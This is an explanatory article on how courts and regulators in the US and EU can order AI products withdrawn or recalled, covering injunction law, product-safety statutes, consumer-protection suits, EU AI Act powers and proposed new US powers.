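# Court-ordered withdrawal of AI products as a safety remedy

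## What a withdrawal order is and what it acts on

A withdrawal order is a binding order that takes an AI product, or part of it, out of use for some or all of its users. A court or a government agency with the legal power can issue one. Some orders cover an entire model, while others remove a single feature, exclude a group of users such as children, or lock one person's account. They all raise the practical questions of whether a court can take an unsafe AI product off the market and how anyone would know when it may return.

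Courts and regulators have decades of experience with unsafe cars and drugs. Returning a car to the market is the easy part, because the maker can fit a new brake component and an engineer can inspect it before sales resume. An AI product has no such component to inspect. A chatbot that refuses a dangerous request in one wording may comply with it in another, and the same wording can produce different answers on different tries. Withdrawing the product can also be hard, because it may be a file that thousands of people have already copied.

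### The legal terms

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, backed by penalties for disobedience. For example, a judge might order a factory to stop emptying waste into a river. Making the factory pay the fishermen downstream would instead be an award of damages, which comes after the harm.

A judge makes an interim order before trial, to hold things in place while the case runs. US courts use two main kinds. A temporary restraining order is for emergencies and normally lasts days or weeks. A preliminary injunction, which Florida's courts call a "temporary" injunction, normally lasts until the case is over. The *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) that Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco issued in a dispute between the AI developer Anthropic and the US government is typical in applying "pending final resolution of this action or further order of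 this Court". Even a temporary order can last for months. In a continuing trademark lawsuit over the name "io" for a line of devices, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was under one for ten months, from June 2025 until a judge replaced it with a preliminary injunction in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Barred From Using ‘io’ Name for Devices in Trademark Suit* (2026).

A permanent injunction comes at the end of a case and has no fixed expiry, though a court can later change or lift it. A court can use one to bar a roofing firm from the trade if it finds that the firm has systematically cheated its customers.

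Product-safety law adds two more terms. A recall is the removal or repair of products that users already have, as when a carmaker replaces the airbags in cars on the road. A stop-sale order bars new sales or sign-ups but doesn't affect existing units or users. For example, an order to stop selling contaminated petrol doesn't cover the fuel already in people's tanks.

A consent decree is a settlement that a court adopts as its own order and can enforce. For example, a food company might agree with the government to clean up a plant and admit inspectors, and a judge then signs the terms. If the company violates those terms, it has disobeyed a court order as well as broken a contract.

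The newest term is "model deletion order", also called "algorithmic disgorgement", which means an order to destroy models or algorithms that a company built from unlawfully obtained data. The nearest equivalent outside AI is an order to destroy pirated records and the plates used to press them.

### The layers of an AI product

An AI product has several parts, and a withdrawal order can act on any of them. The developer builds the model from training data, which consists of text and images. Training turns that data into weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run it. The provider adds safety filters, which check requests and answers and block some of them, and system instructions, which are text placed before every conversation to set how the model should behave. Users reach the model through an app or a website, and their accounts determine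 who has access.

A withdrawal order should specify whether it covers a product or the underlying model, because one model can support several products. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for example, run on the same model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Withdrawing the model would remove both products, but withdrawing only Fable 5 would leave the same weights running as Mythos 5.

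The repair can also change a different part of the system from the part withdrawn. When the US Commerce Department's order of June 2026 led Anthropic to shut off both products, the technical fix Anthropic described was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors each exchange, trained to block the technique that had worried the government. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming work.

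Litigants have sought orders against most layers of the AI stack. Publishers targeted training data when they asked a US court for an interim order over Anthropic's use of song lyrics to train Claude. The court refused because the publishers had not proved the kind of harm that justifies such an order. *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims*, by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, stresses that technical difficulty was not the reason, even though obeying might have meant retraining the model or machine unlearning (changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been used). *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a request aimed at safeguards. In July 2026, the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, build permanent safeguards into its chatbot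 Grok.

Courts have focused less on system instructions, but these seem a natural way to meet some legal duties. Nevada, for example, prohibits AI systems from posing as mental-health providers. *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT* (Scribner, 2026) lists this rule among the ways US states already restrict AI. An AI company could partly comply by giving the model a few sentences of instruction.

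Some orders are narrow, and cover only a feature's name or one user's account. A federal judge barred OpenAI from using the name "cameo" for features of its video generator Sora, but the order did not affect the model itself, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Blocked From Using ‘Cameo’ Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit* (2026). In April 2026, a state judge in San Francisco ordered OpenAI to keep one man's ChatGPT account locked for about three weeks, until a hearing on a longer injunction. His former girlfriend had accused him of using the chatbot to harass her, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

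Orders on the upper layers take little effort to obey and affect few other people, but they are easier to get round. A locked-out user can try to open a second account, and users can defeat filters with "jailbreaks", prompts that slip a forbidden request past the safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently prevent every jailbreak. Anthropic has an interest in the point but is probably right. An order against the weights or the training data is more thorough, but it takes the product away from everyone who was using it harmlessly.

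### Four forms of delivery

How much a provider can actually withdraw depends on where the software runs.

A hosted model runs on servers the provider owns or rents, so the provider can withdraw it by no longer answering requests. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic received the Commerce Department's order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time and disabled both models late the same day. Cutting off only some users is harder. The order covered foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. Restricting access by location is easier. Scribner notes that a provider can use location-based restrictions to limit features or services in a single US state, though it might prefer to change the product nationwide.

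Older product-safety terms are also less clear when applied to hosted models. Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model", but its customers had no copies to return. Switching off the servers ended both new and existing use at once. A stop-sale order still makes sense for a hosted model, because the provider can close sign-ups and keep serving existing customers.

The owner of an app store can remove an app's listing, which stops new downloads but leaves the app on every phone that already has it, much as a stop-sale order would. Many AI apps only pass questions to a hosted model, so the provider can stop installed copies from working by refusing those requests at its servers. An app that runs a model on the phone may keep working until the phone's owner updates or deletes it.

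One product can also have several such routes to its users. Grok reaches people through its own phone apps, its website and the social network X, as Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) sets out. Removing the apps from the stores would leave the other two routes open.

Withdrawing AI software from a car or a medical device most resembles a traditional recall. The machine belongs to someone who has paid for it and may depend on it. If it has a wireless connection, the maker can disable the feature with an update. Otherwise, the owner has to bring it in or a technician has to visit, and some owners will never respond. An abrupt shutdown can itself cause harm, for instance if a driver-assistance system cuts out on a motorway or a pump stops dosing a patient. A careful order would therefore usually require a repair or a staged switch-off before requiring removal.

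Anyone can download and keep the weights of an open-weight model, so the provider controls very little after release. It can take down its own download page and close any hosted version it runs, but it cannot reach the copies on other people's computers, and whoever runs a copy can leave out the provider's filters and system instructions. For example, governments have restricted the chatbot of the Chinese developer DeepSeek more often than any other chatbot, according to a count by Surfshark, a VPN company. But DeepSeek also publishes the weights of its main models, and blocking the chatbot does not affect downloaded copies.

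| Form of delivery | What the provider can switch off | What may keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The model, for everyone, within hours | Any copy that another company runs on its own servers |
| App in a store | New downloads, with the store's help; the service too, if the app relies on the provider's servers | Installed apps that run the model on the phone |
| Software in a car or medical device | The feature, by wireless update | Machines that are offline or that nobody brings in |
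| Open-weight model | The provider's own download page and hosted version | Every copy that someone has already downloaded |

### The record as of December 2026

No court appears to have ordered a general-purpose model withdrawn entirely. Court orders against AI products have been narrower. Besides the locked account and the two trademark injunctions, the main one is the Amsterdam District Court's March 2026 order barring Grok from producing certain sexual images. Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*, called it the first binding injunction of its kind in Europe.

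Plaintiffs are asking for much more. Earlier in 2026, Kentucky sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, in the first state action against an AI chatbot according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes three larger efforts that were under way by mid-November. Florida's motion to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight was still undecided. Eight other states had sued OpenAI in October, seeking financial penalties and an order against developing self-improving models unless the company can ensure they are aligned with human values. A group of nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX's AI division under California's law on unfair business practices to block further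 development of the most advanced models.

These cases mostly concern models that do not exist yet. As Claims Journal describes the cases, no plaintiff asks a court to switch off an existing general-purpose model for all its users. Even if every plaintiff won, today's ChatGPT could probably stay on the market in some form.

Government agencies have gone further than courts. An agency can usually act without a trial, and a company that thinks the order unlawful must comply and sue. The Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has come closest so far to a full withdrawal of a general-purpose model. It took effect on 12 June 2026, and the department itself ended it on 30 June, as Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* records. Even so, its text did not require a shutdown for everyone, and Anthropic's other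 models stayed available throughout. Regulators elsewhere have blocked chatbots within their borders, beginning with Italy's suspension of ChatGPT for nearly a month in 2023. Surfshark counts 14 government-ordered chatbot bans in 13 countries, a figure to treat with some caution because people buy the company's product partly to get round such bans.

Courts review an agency's actions afterwards and can undo them. In early 2026 the US government told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and labelled the company a risk to the military supply chain. Judge Lin put both measures on hold in March until she could decide the case, as Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) reported. Her court later examined the administrative record, the documents the government used to justify its actions. The US District Court for the Northern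 District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls that record "slim" in its opening. A judge in that position mainly asks whether the officials had the power and the reasons to act, and may never consider whether the product is safe.

A withdrawal order binds the parties it names, and sometimes those working with them, while a statute binds everyone within its scope. The European Union's ban on AI "nudification" tools, which undress people in photographs, took effect in the first week of December 2026. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) asks whether Europe needed another rule or needed to enforce the ones it had, and treats the European Commission's investigation into Grok as the test.

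Companies also withdraw or hold back products without a court order, usually under pressure. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the US government asked OpenAI in the summer of 2026 to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. After Florida filed its motion, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had further safeguards, according to Claims Journal. Such a pause can come faster than any judgment and may go further than a judge would be willing to order. But OpenAI alone decides which safeguards are enough, and it would not violate any order by resuming early.

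## Finding a court or agency with the power to order withdrawal

A judge can order a dangerous product off the market only if someone brings a case under a law that covers the product and allows that kind of order. In the United States, people hurt by a product usually sue under product-liability law, where the remedy is nearly always money. Government agencies enforce most of the laws that allow withdrawal, and legislators wrote many of those laws with products such as cars, toys and pacemakers in mind.

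### Private product-liability suits

Product liability law lets a person sue the maker or seller of a defective product. In the US it is mainly state law. Judges in many states draw on the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a 1998 summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of senior lawyers and judges.

The Restatement sorts defects into manufacturing defects, design defects and failures to warn, according to Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship. A manufacturing defect is a fault in one unit, such as a tyre with a badly bonded tread. Users of a chatbot generally share the same model, so claims against AI companies mostly concern design and warnings. To prove a design defect, the plaintiff usually has to show that a safer, reasonable alternative design was available when the company sold the product. For a chatbot, that might be a version that breaks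 off a role-play when a child mentions suicide. The alternative-design requirement is easily the most controversial part of the Restatement, according to the law-journal commentary *Restatement Third, Torts*. In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff argues that the maker did not disclose a foreseeable risk.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let both kinds of claim proceed against Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, in a case about a teenager's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product rather than a service, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026), and also allowed claims against Google, which had supplied computing infrastructure. The ruling did not settle whether the design was defective, because at that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would support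 a legal claim.

A plaintiff who proves that a safer design existed has already established much of what an injunction would need to say. Courts still normally award damages, because the suit concerns one person's past injury, and withdrawing the product from everyone else would not compensate that person. The company can pay and keep selling the same product. It will redesign the product if it expects future claims to cost more than the redesign.

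Plaintiffs have also argued that the company should have recalled the product, but Section 11 of the Restatement limits this claim. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order under a statute or regulation specifically required the recall, or if the seller chose to carry out a recall. In either case, the seller must also have acted unreasonably. The drafters reasoned that makers constantly improve their products and would face incalculable costs if every safety improvement created a duty to recall the older version. They also considered agencies better placed than courts to gather data on the effects of a recall.

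Bexis (2024), on the Drug and Device Law blog, lists decisions rejecting a duty to recall under the laws of more than 30 states, for products from a crossbow to a baby swing. Bexis writes from the defence side, but the list includes decisions by several state supreme courts, whose reasons are fairly consistent. In a 2010 case about a lift truck, New York's highest court saw no need for a separate duty because the plaintiff's argument for a recall was the same as the argument that the truck should never have been sold. Kentucky's Supreme Court held in 2003 that recalls belong to administrative agencies.

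These cases concern damages for failing to recall a product, but judges have been just as wary of ordering recalls themselves. In a 1982 case about a contraceptive device, a federal judge in Massachusetts observed that no court had ever ordered a recall campaign under state law.

Only some of this reasoning applies to AI. A Georgia appeal court worried about the enormous cost of finding, recalling and replacing mass-market goods, but the provider of a hosted model has no customers' copies to find. The point about improvements is stronger for AI than for lift trucks, because developers may release a safer model every few months, and each release could make the last one look defective. Courts would also still have to judge how much harmless use the public would lose, which they say agencies do better.

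The exception for voluntary recalls could also apply when a company restricts who can use a product. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop minors from having open-ended chats, according to Bloomberg Law. If a company enforced such a restriction with an age check that any child could pass, an injured user might argue that it had begun a recall and carried it out carelessly. No court appears to have ruled on that argument for a chatbot.

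### When judges have considered ordering a recall

Most of the precedent comes from car cases. In October 2000 a California judge ordered Ford to recall about 1.7 million cars and trucks, an order that the Las Vegas Sun's *Nevada Ford dealers watch California recall* described as unprecedented. Ford had mounted an ignition module too close to the engine's heat, so vehicles could stall in traffic, and the judge found that Ford had misled consumers about this. According to Trailer Life's *Judge Orders Ford Recall*, the judge left the timing and method to a court-appointed official, and Ford said it would appeal. The plaintiffs had avoided product liability claims and relied on California's consumer-protection statutes. They never showed that the stalling had killed or hurt anyone.

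The next big request came when Firestone tyres were coming apart, often on Ford Explorers, and owners asked a federal court in Indiana to order a nationwide recall. Judge Barker (2001), in *In Re Bridgestone/Firestone, Inc*, dismissed the request because of pre-emption, the constitutional rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law.

Courts normally presume that Congress did not mean to displace state law on health and safety. Barker found that the presumption did not apply to vehicle recalls, because the states had never played a significant part in them and a federal agency had run them since 1974. She also considered how closely Congress had regulated recalls in the federal Safety Act, which covers what a recall notice must contain and even the use of first-class mail. The agency can also decide, after hearing from the public, that a defect is too minor to need a recall, and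 a judge who ordered one anyway would in effect overrule the agency. The owners replied that people were dying while the agency deliberated. Barker acknowledged the "moral force" of this argument but held that it was up to the agency and Congress to fix the delay.

Barker doubted that state law allowed such an order. The 2000 Ford order was the only example anyone had shown her, and the judge in that case had not explained the legal reasoning. A state judge in the Philadelphia Courts likewise found no authority to grant the injunction tyre owners there wanted. Still, Barker thought the question close enough to certify her decision for immediate appeal.

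Three years later a federal judge in California disagreed with her. Intake manifolds were cracking in several Ford models, and the plaintiffs alleged that Ford had offered free replacements almost entirely to fleet buyers, such as taxi companies and police forces, without informing ordinary owners. They asked for an injunction under California's Unfair Competition Law. In *Chamberlan v. Ford Motor Co*, Judge Wilken (2004) refused to dismiss the claim.

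Wilken reasoned that a recall was a remedy and could not itself be a field of regulation. She identified the fields at issue as road safety and unfair business practices, which states have long regulated, so she applied the presumption in favour of state law. She relied on a clause in the Safety Act under which its remedies are "in addition to" those of state law, and she read the Act as putting safety first and national uniformity second. But her case was easier than Barker's, because the plaintiffs represented only California owners and Ford had already started a partial recall, which an order would have expanded to include everyone. Her ruling let the claim go forward but did not order a recall.

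Wilken seems to have the better reading of the clause, though Barker's practical worry about a judge and an agency running competing recalls is reasonable. Their disagreement matters less for AI because both cases depended on a federal recall statute, and no such statute covers chatbots. An AI company therefore cannot use Barker's main argument, pre-emption, unless Congress passes a recall law for AI. It can still repeat her doubt about whether state law allows a recall at all.

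A claimant can also lose because the manufacturer has already announced a recall. Arrienne Winzler sued Toyota over engine computers that made 2006 Corollas prone to stall, and asked the court to order Toyota to notify owners and pay for repairs. Just as she began her appeal, Toyota announced a recall under the Safety Act. Judge Gorsuch (2012), in *Winzler v. Toyota Motor Sales U.S.A., Inc*, held the case "prudentially moot", meaning that even if the court had the power to act, it should not duplicate relief that another branch of government had already promised.

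Under the test Gorsuch applied, a claimant can keep the case from being dismissed by showing a "cognizable danger" that the agency's process will fail. The evidence must show more than a bare possibility of failure, but failure need not be likely. Winzler objected that Toyota's recall was voluntary. Gorsuch answered that the same duties and penalties follow once a manufacturer notifies the agency, whoever starts the process. Winzler also wanted to be able to return to a judge if Toyota fell short, but he held that a different enforcement process was not evidence of a worse one. Inside Class Actions' *Another Federal Court Holds That Recall Moots Class Action Claims* (2024) reports a similar result in Michigan after Ford recalled vehicles whose fuel injectors could crack and cause fires.

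An AI company that fixes its product during a lawsuit will probably cite *Winzler*, but the comparison is weak. Toyota's promise counted because a statute required Toyota to keep it and an agency could fine the company if it didn't. A chatbot company that voluntarily adds a safeguard can later remove it. A judge might still find an injunction no longer necessary, but would need to consider how reliable the company's promise was.

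### The recall statutes

US agencies have recall powers that courts have been reluctant to claim. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a manufacturer to notify owners and repair a safety defect for free, after giving interested people a chance to comment. This power covers car software, which manufacturers now often repair by wireless update. NHTSA could not recall a chatbot on a driver's phone, even if it distracted the driver, because the chatbot is not part of the vehicle.

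The Consumer Product Safety Commission covers most household goods. After holding its own hearing, it can order a company to stop selling a hazardous product and to repair it, replace it or refund its price. Section 12 of the Consumer Product Safety Act also lets the commission go straight to a federal court, where it must show an imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness or severe injury. The judge can order a public warning, a recall or a refund, or have the goods seized, even before the case is over.

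The government used section 12 against the main distributors of all-terrain vehicles in 1987. The resulting consent decrees ended the sale of new three-wheeled models but did not make the companies buy back the ones people already owned, so in product-safety terms they were stop-sale orders rather than recalls.

Section 12 is probably the nearest thing in US law to a general power of court-ordered withdrawal for safety. It is harder to apply to AI because it covers only consumer products, and a consumer product must be an "article" for use in a home, at school or in recreation. A talking toy, including its software, is plainly an article, but whether an app that runs on someone else's servers is one remains unsettled. The Florida ruling on Character.AI helps only a little, because the judge applied state injury law, not this statute. The product must also pose a risk of death, injury or illness,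 which might cover encouragement of self-harm but would not obviously cover loneliness or lost social skills.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order a company to stop distributing a medical device, and then to recall it, if there is a reasonable probability that the device will cause serious harm or death. Software can count as a device even without hardware, depending on what its maker intends it for. A program for diagnosing depression is a device, but a companion chatbot generally is not, even if people confide in it. The classification is less clear when a service presents its characters as professionals. According to Bloomberg Law, Kentucky alleges in its complaint against Character.AI that the service labelled some chatbots as "psychologists" and "therapists". Those labels might be evidence of a medical purpose, although the company could answer that they were fiction.

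The recall statutes therefore do not cover general-purpose chatbots. The Commerce Department had no power under safety law to force Anthropic's two models offline in June 2026, but it did so using export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology from foreigners.

### Consumer-protection and public-nuisance suits

Every US state has a statute against unfair or deceptive business practices, and its attorney general can usually ask a court for an injunction under it. Because the statute provides for this, the state does not have to extend injury law or wait for a victim to sue. Kentucky is seeking a permanent injunction against Character Technologies on this basis, along with penalties and the company's profits. The state alleges that the company told parents and minors the service was safe and suitable for children when it was not.

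An injunction is limited to addressing the violation. If the violation is a false statement, the company can correct the statement and keep offering the product. The Florida judge allowed consumer-protection claims over chatbots that pose as real people or licensed professionals, but a prominent notice might resolve much of that complaint. A claimant who wants the product withdrawn does better to argue that offering it at all is unfair or breaks another law.

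California's Unfair Competition Law suits that argument because it covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. The word "unlawful" lets a claimant sue over a breach of almost any other statute and ask for an injunction against it. The judge may make whatever orders are necessary to prevent the practice, as Wilken set out. Both prosecutors and private claimants can use the law, but since 2004 private claimants have had to show that they lost money or property. The nonprofits suing the leading AI developers rely on this law. They may meet the loss requirement, because California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can do so by diverting its own resources to counter the practice.

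Public nuisance is an older doctrine that lets a state or city sue over an unreasonable interference with a right the whole public shares, such as clean water or a clear road. The traditional remedy is an order to end the interference. California courts used the doctrine to make paint companies pay for removing lead paint from older homes. But in 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against the opioid maker Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law does not cover the sale of lawful products.

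AI companies would rely on the Oklahoma decision. A chatbot that harms individual users also looks more like a bad product than a nuisance such as a blocked road, although a model that helped attackers shut down a power grid would fit nuisance doctrine better. States may bring nuisance claims anyway. According to Bloomberg Law, the private firm representing Kentucky had a leading role in the opioid and social-media litigation, where governments used such claims heavily.

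At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive practices across most industries. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets it ask a federal court for an injunction against a company that is breaking the law or is about to. For decades the FTC also used this section to recover money for consumers, until the Supreme Court held unanimously in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the section allows only injunctions. The FTC can still pursue money through slower procedures, and the ruling did not reduce its ability to seek a product's withdrawal.

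To show that a practice is unfair, the FTC must prove that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits do not outweigh it. The benefits of a widely used chatbot will be the main obstacle to withdrawing it. It is easier to win a claim about one feature, or about children, who are less able to look after themselves. The FTC has used settlements to make companies delete models, and in September 2025 it opened an inquiry into chatbots' effects on children.

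### The European Union

EU law gives regulators the clearest powers to order the withdrawal of AI products. If a national authority finds that an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights and breaks the AI Act, it can require the company to fix, withdraw or recall the system, normally within 15 working days at most. If the company does not comply, the authority can prohibit or restrict the system in its own country.

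The Act also removes the awkwardness of applying old terms to hosted software by defining "recall" to include taking a system out of service or disabling its use, as well as getting it back. "Withdrawal" has a narrower meaning than in everyday speech. It means preventing a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market, which is closer to a stop-sale order.

These powers have applied since August 2026, but some of the duties they enforce do not yet apply. The amendments that introduced the ban on "nudification" tools also postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit, until December 2027 or later. Until then, an authority can cite fewer breaches to justify withdrawing a hiring tool, though it can already act against practices that the Act bans outright.

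The European Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office, which also oversees systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act calls this a "request", but a provider that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a provider to reduce a risk if the Commission's own evaluation has raised serious and well-founded concern about harm on a European scale. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet their duties under the Act.

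Data-protection authorities have an older and more frequently used power. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), they can temporarily or permanently ban a company from processing personal data. A chatbot has to process what its users type, so such a ban can take it offline in a country. Italy's authority used this power against ChatGPT in 2023. Two months earlier, it had used it against the companion chatbot Replika, partly because of the risk to children. But an authority can use the power only when data-protection law has been breached. It might not cover a model that explained how to make a nerve agent, even though that model would be far more dangerous than one with a poor privacy notice.

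Under the new Product Liability Directive, private claimants can seek only compensation. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product, and covers medically recognised psychological harm. A court deciding whether a product was defective must take account of any recall or other safety intervention by a regulator, so a withdrawal can help a claimant's case. Consumer associations can seek an injunction under a separate directive on collective lawsuits, which the AI Act extended to breaches of its own rules.

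### Two proposals for new US powers

Law professor Gaia Bernstein (2026), in *From Bans to Recalls*, proposes filling the American gap for companion chatbots by requiring companies to prove new ones safe before launch and empowering an agency to recall those already in use. She leaves open whether the agency should be the FDA, the FTC or a new body. Its power over a product would depend on the product's effect on health, regardless of the maker's intended purpose. Companies would have to report harms and changes in how people use their products, such as changes in the hours users spend with a bot.

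Bernstein does not expect the agency to order many recalls. Most recalls of cars and medical devices are voluntary, she argues, because manufacturers know regulators could order a recall if they didn't act themselves. A company that makes its chatbot less addictive on its own loses users to its rivals, but a recall power applies to all of them. To reach companies abroad, she would have Apple and Google remove offending apps from their US stores.

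Several bills would bar minors from chatbots that simulate companionship, and critics call these bills bans. Bernstein's other argument is that they are recalls, because a company could bring its product back after making it safe. This is only partly convincing, because under a recall statute an agency identifies a defect and checks the repair. A law that excludes children from a type of product has no such procedure, although a company could redesign its chatbot so that it no longer belonged to that type.

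Bernstein's conditions for returning a product to the market vary widely in difficulty. An agency can test whether a chatbot encourages self-harm, but she would also have companies show that their products do not disrupt children's social development, which could take years. The evidence on companionship is mixed. She cites research that found some benefits from moderate use but more loneliness with heavy, long-term use, and a study in which 3% of participants said that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. A recall could leave some of those people worse off. Bernstein is right that the power to order withdrawal is missing, but her proposal would be stronger if it started with the harms that an agency can measure.

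Anthropic has proposed a much narrower power in a confidential draft of a federal bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by petitioning a federal court (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

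Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or outside evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft includes no instruction to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. A judge might consider that harm anyway, but a developer's lawyers would point to the omission.

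Anthropic has some reason to want a judge involved, since the Commerce Department imposed and lifted its June order without one. But Anthropic would also benefit from a high threshold, and the draft sets a very high one. Under Section 12 of the Consumer Product Safety Act, an agency also goes to court over an imminent danger, but it doesn't have to predict 50 casualties. Imminence may be the hardest part to prove for a new model, because the danger usually depends on what an unknown user will do with it.

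The department would have to make its own case, separate from anything an outside evaluator had said. Developers could pay the evaluators, who would have 72 hours to tell the department about an imminent risk. The draft sets no standards for evaluators and lets them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects them to compete by offering the cheapest, least bothersome audits. If he is right, the department could not rely on their reports for early warning. The rival FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill before Congress since July, also requires outside evaluators but sets standards for them.

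The draft would also bar other federal agencies from suspending a model and, by Hashim's account, stop state courts and legislatures from doing so on grounds of catastrophic risk. Child-safety and civil-rights laws would survive, so a case like Kentucky's could probably continue, but states and nonprofits trying to halt frontier development would face serious obstacles. In the tyre case, Barker had to infer that Congress wanted one agency to control recalls. This draft would make that explicit, and if the Commerce Department were slow or unwilling to act, nobody else could ask a court to stop a model on grounds of catastrophic risk.

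In TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as containing "sensible policies". After several days of criticism, the company conceded that its wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. A better bill would keep review by a judge, lower the threshold, and let a state go to court when the department does not.

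### The routes compared

| Route | Who may use it | What they must show | What a court or agency can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| US product-liability suit | An injured person or their family | A defective design or missing warning that caused harm | Damages; almost never a recall |
| Vehicle-safety statute | NHTSA | A safety defect in a vehicle or its equipment, including software | Notice to owners and free repair |
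| Consumer Product Safety Act, section 12 | Consumer Product Safety Commission, in federal court | An imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness or severe injury from a consumer product | Seizure, public warning, recall, repair or refund |
| Medical-device statute | FDA | A reasonable probability of serious harm or death from a product with a medical purpose | An end to distribution, then recall |
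| State consumer-protection statute | State attorneys general | An unfair or deceptive practice | Injunction and penalties |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Public prosecutors, and private claimants who have lost money or property | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practice | Injunction and the return of money |
| Public nuisance | States and local governments | Unreasonable interference with a right of the whole public | An end to the interference, or payment for the clean-up |
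| FTC Act, section 13(b) | FTC, in federal court | A present or impending violation | Injunction, but no money |
| EU AI Act, AI systems | National authorities, and the AI Office for some systems | A risk to health, safety or rights, usually with a breach of the Act | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | A breach of the provider's duties, or serious concern about a Europe-wide risk | Restriction, withdrawal or recall, with fines for refusal |
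| GDPR | Data-protection authorities | Unlawful processing of personal data | A temporary or permanent ban on processing |
| EU Product Liability Directive | An injured person | A defect that caused harm | Compensation only |
| Bernstein's proposal | An agency yet to be chosen | Harm to users' health, whatever the maker intended | Removal until the company makes the product safe |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Commerce Department, in federal court | An imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a listed cause | A block on a model's release or use |

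## Proving the need for an order before trial

A lawsuit over an AI product can take years to reach trial, and the developer will probably have replaced the model long before then. Anyone who wants the product withdrawn sooner has to ask for an interim order. The judge must decide with only part of the evidence and may restrain a company that later wins, so courts want more than a promising case.

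### The federal test

Federal courts usually apply the test from the Supreme Court's decision in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). Applicants must show that they will probably win the case, that they will probably suffer irreparable harm while they wait for trial, that the balance of hardships favours them, and that an order would serve the public interest. Harm is irreparable if money paid after the trial could not make up for it, which is true of a death but usually not of a lost licence fee.

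In *Winter*, environmental groups wanted the US Navy to limit its use of sonar in exercises off southern California because the noise can injure whales. The appeals court had held that a possibility of irreparable harm was enough to justify an order before trial. The Supreme Court required the harm to be likely, and added that the Navy's need for realistic training would outweigh the groups' interests even if harm was likely. The Navy had stressed that it had trained in those waters for 40 years without a documented injury to a marine mammal. An AI developer can similarly argue that a harm is unlikely because it has not happened yet, although no chatbot has been in use for nearly that long.

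Federal courts in California apply a slightly less strict test. If the hardship would fall much more heavily on the applicant, raising serious questions about the merits can be enough, but the applicant must still show that irreparable harm is likely.

A claimant who wins at trial may still be refused a permanent injunction. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a jury had found that eBay infringed a patent, and the appeals court treated an injunction as almost automatic. The Supreme Court instead required the patent's owner to show that it had suffered irreparable harm, that money would not adequately compensate it, that the balance of hardships favoured an injunction, and that an injunction would not harm the public interest. A claimant could therefore prove that a chatbot company broke the law and still fail to get the chatbot withdrawn.

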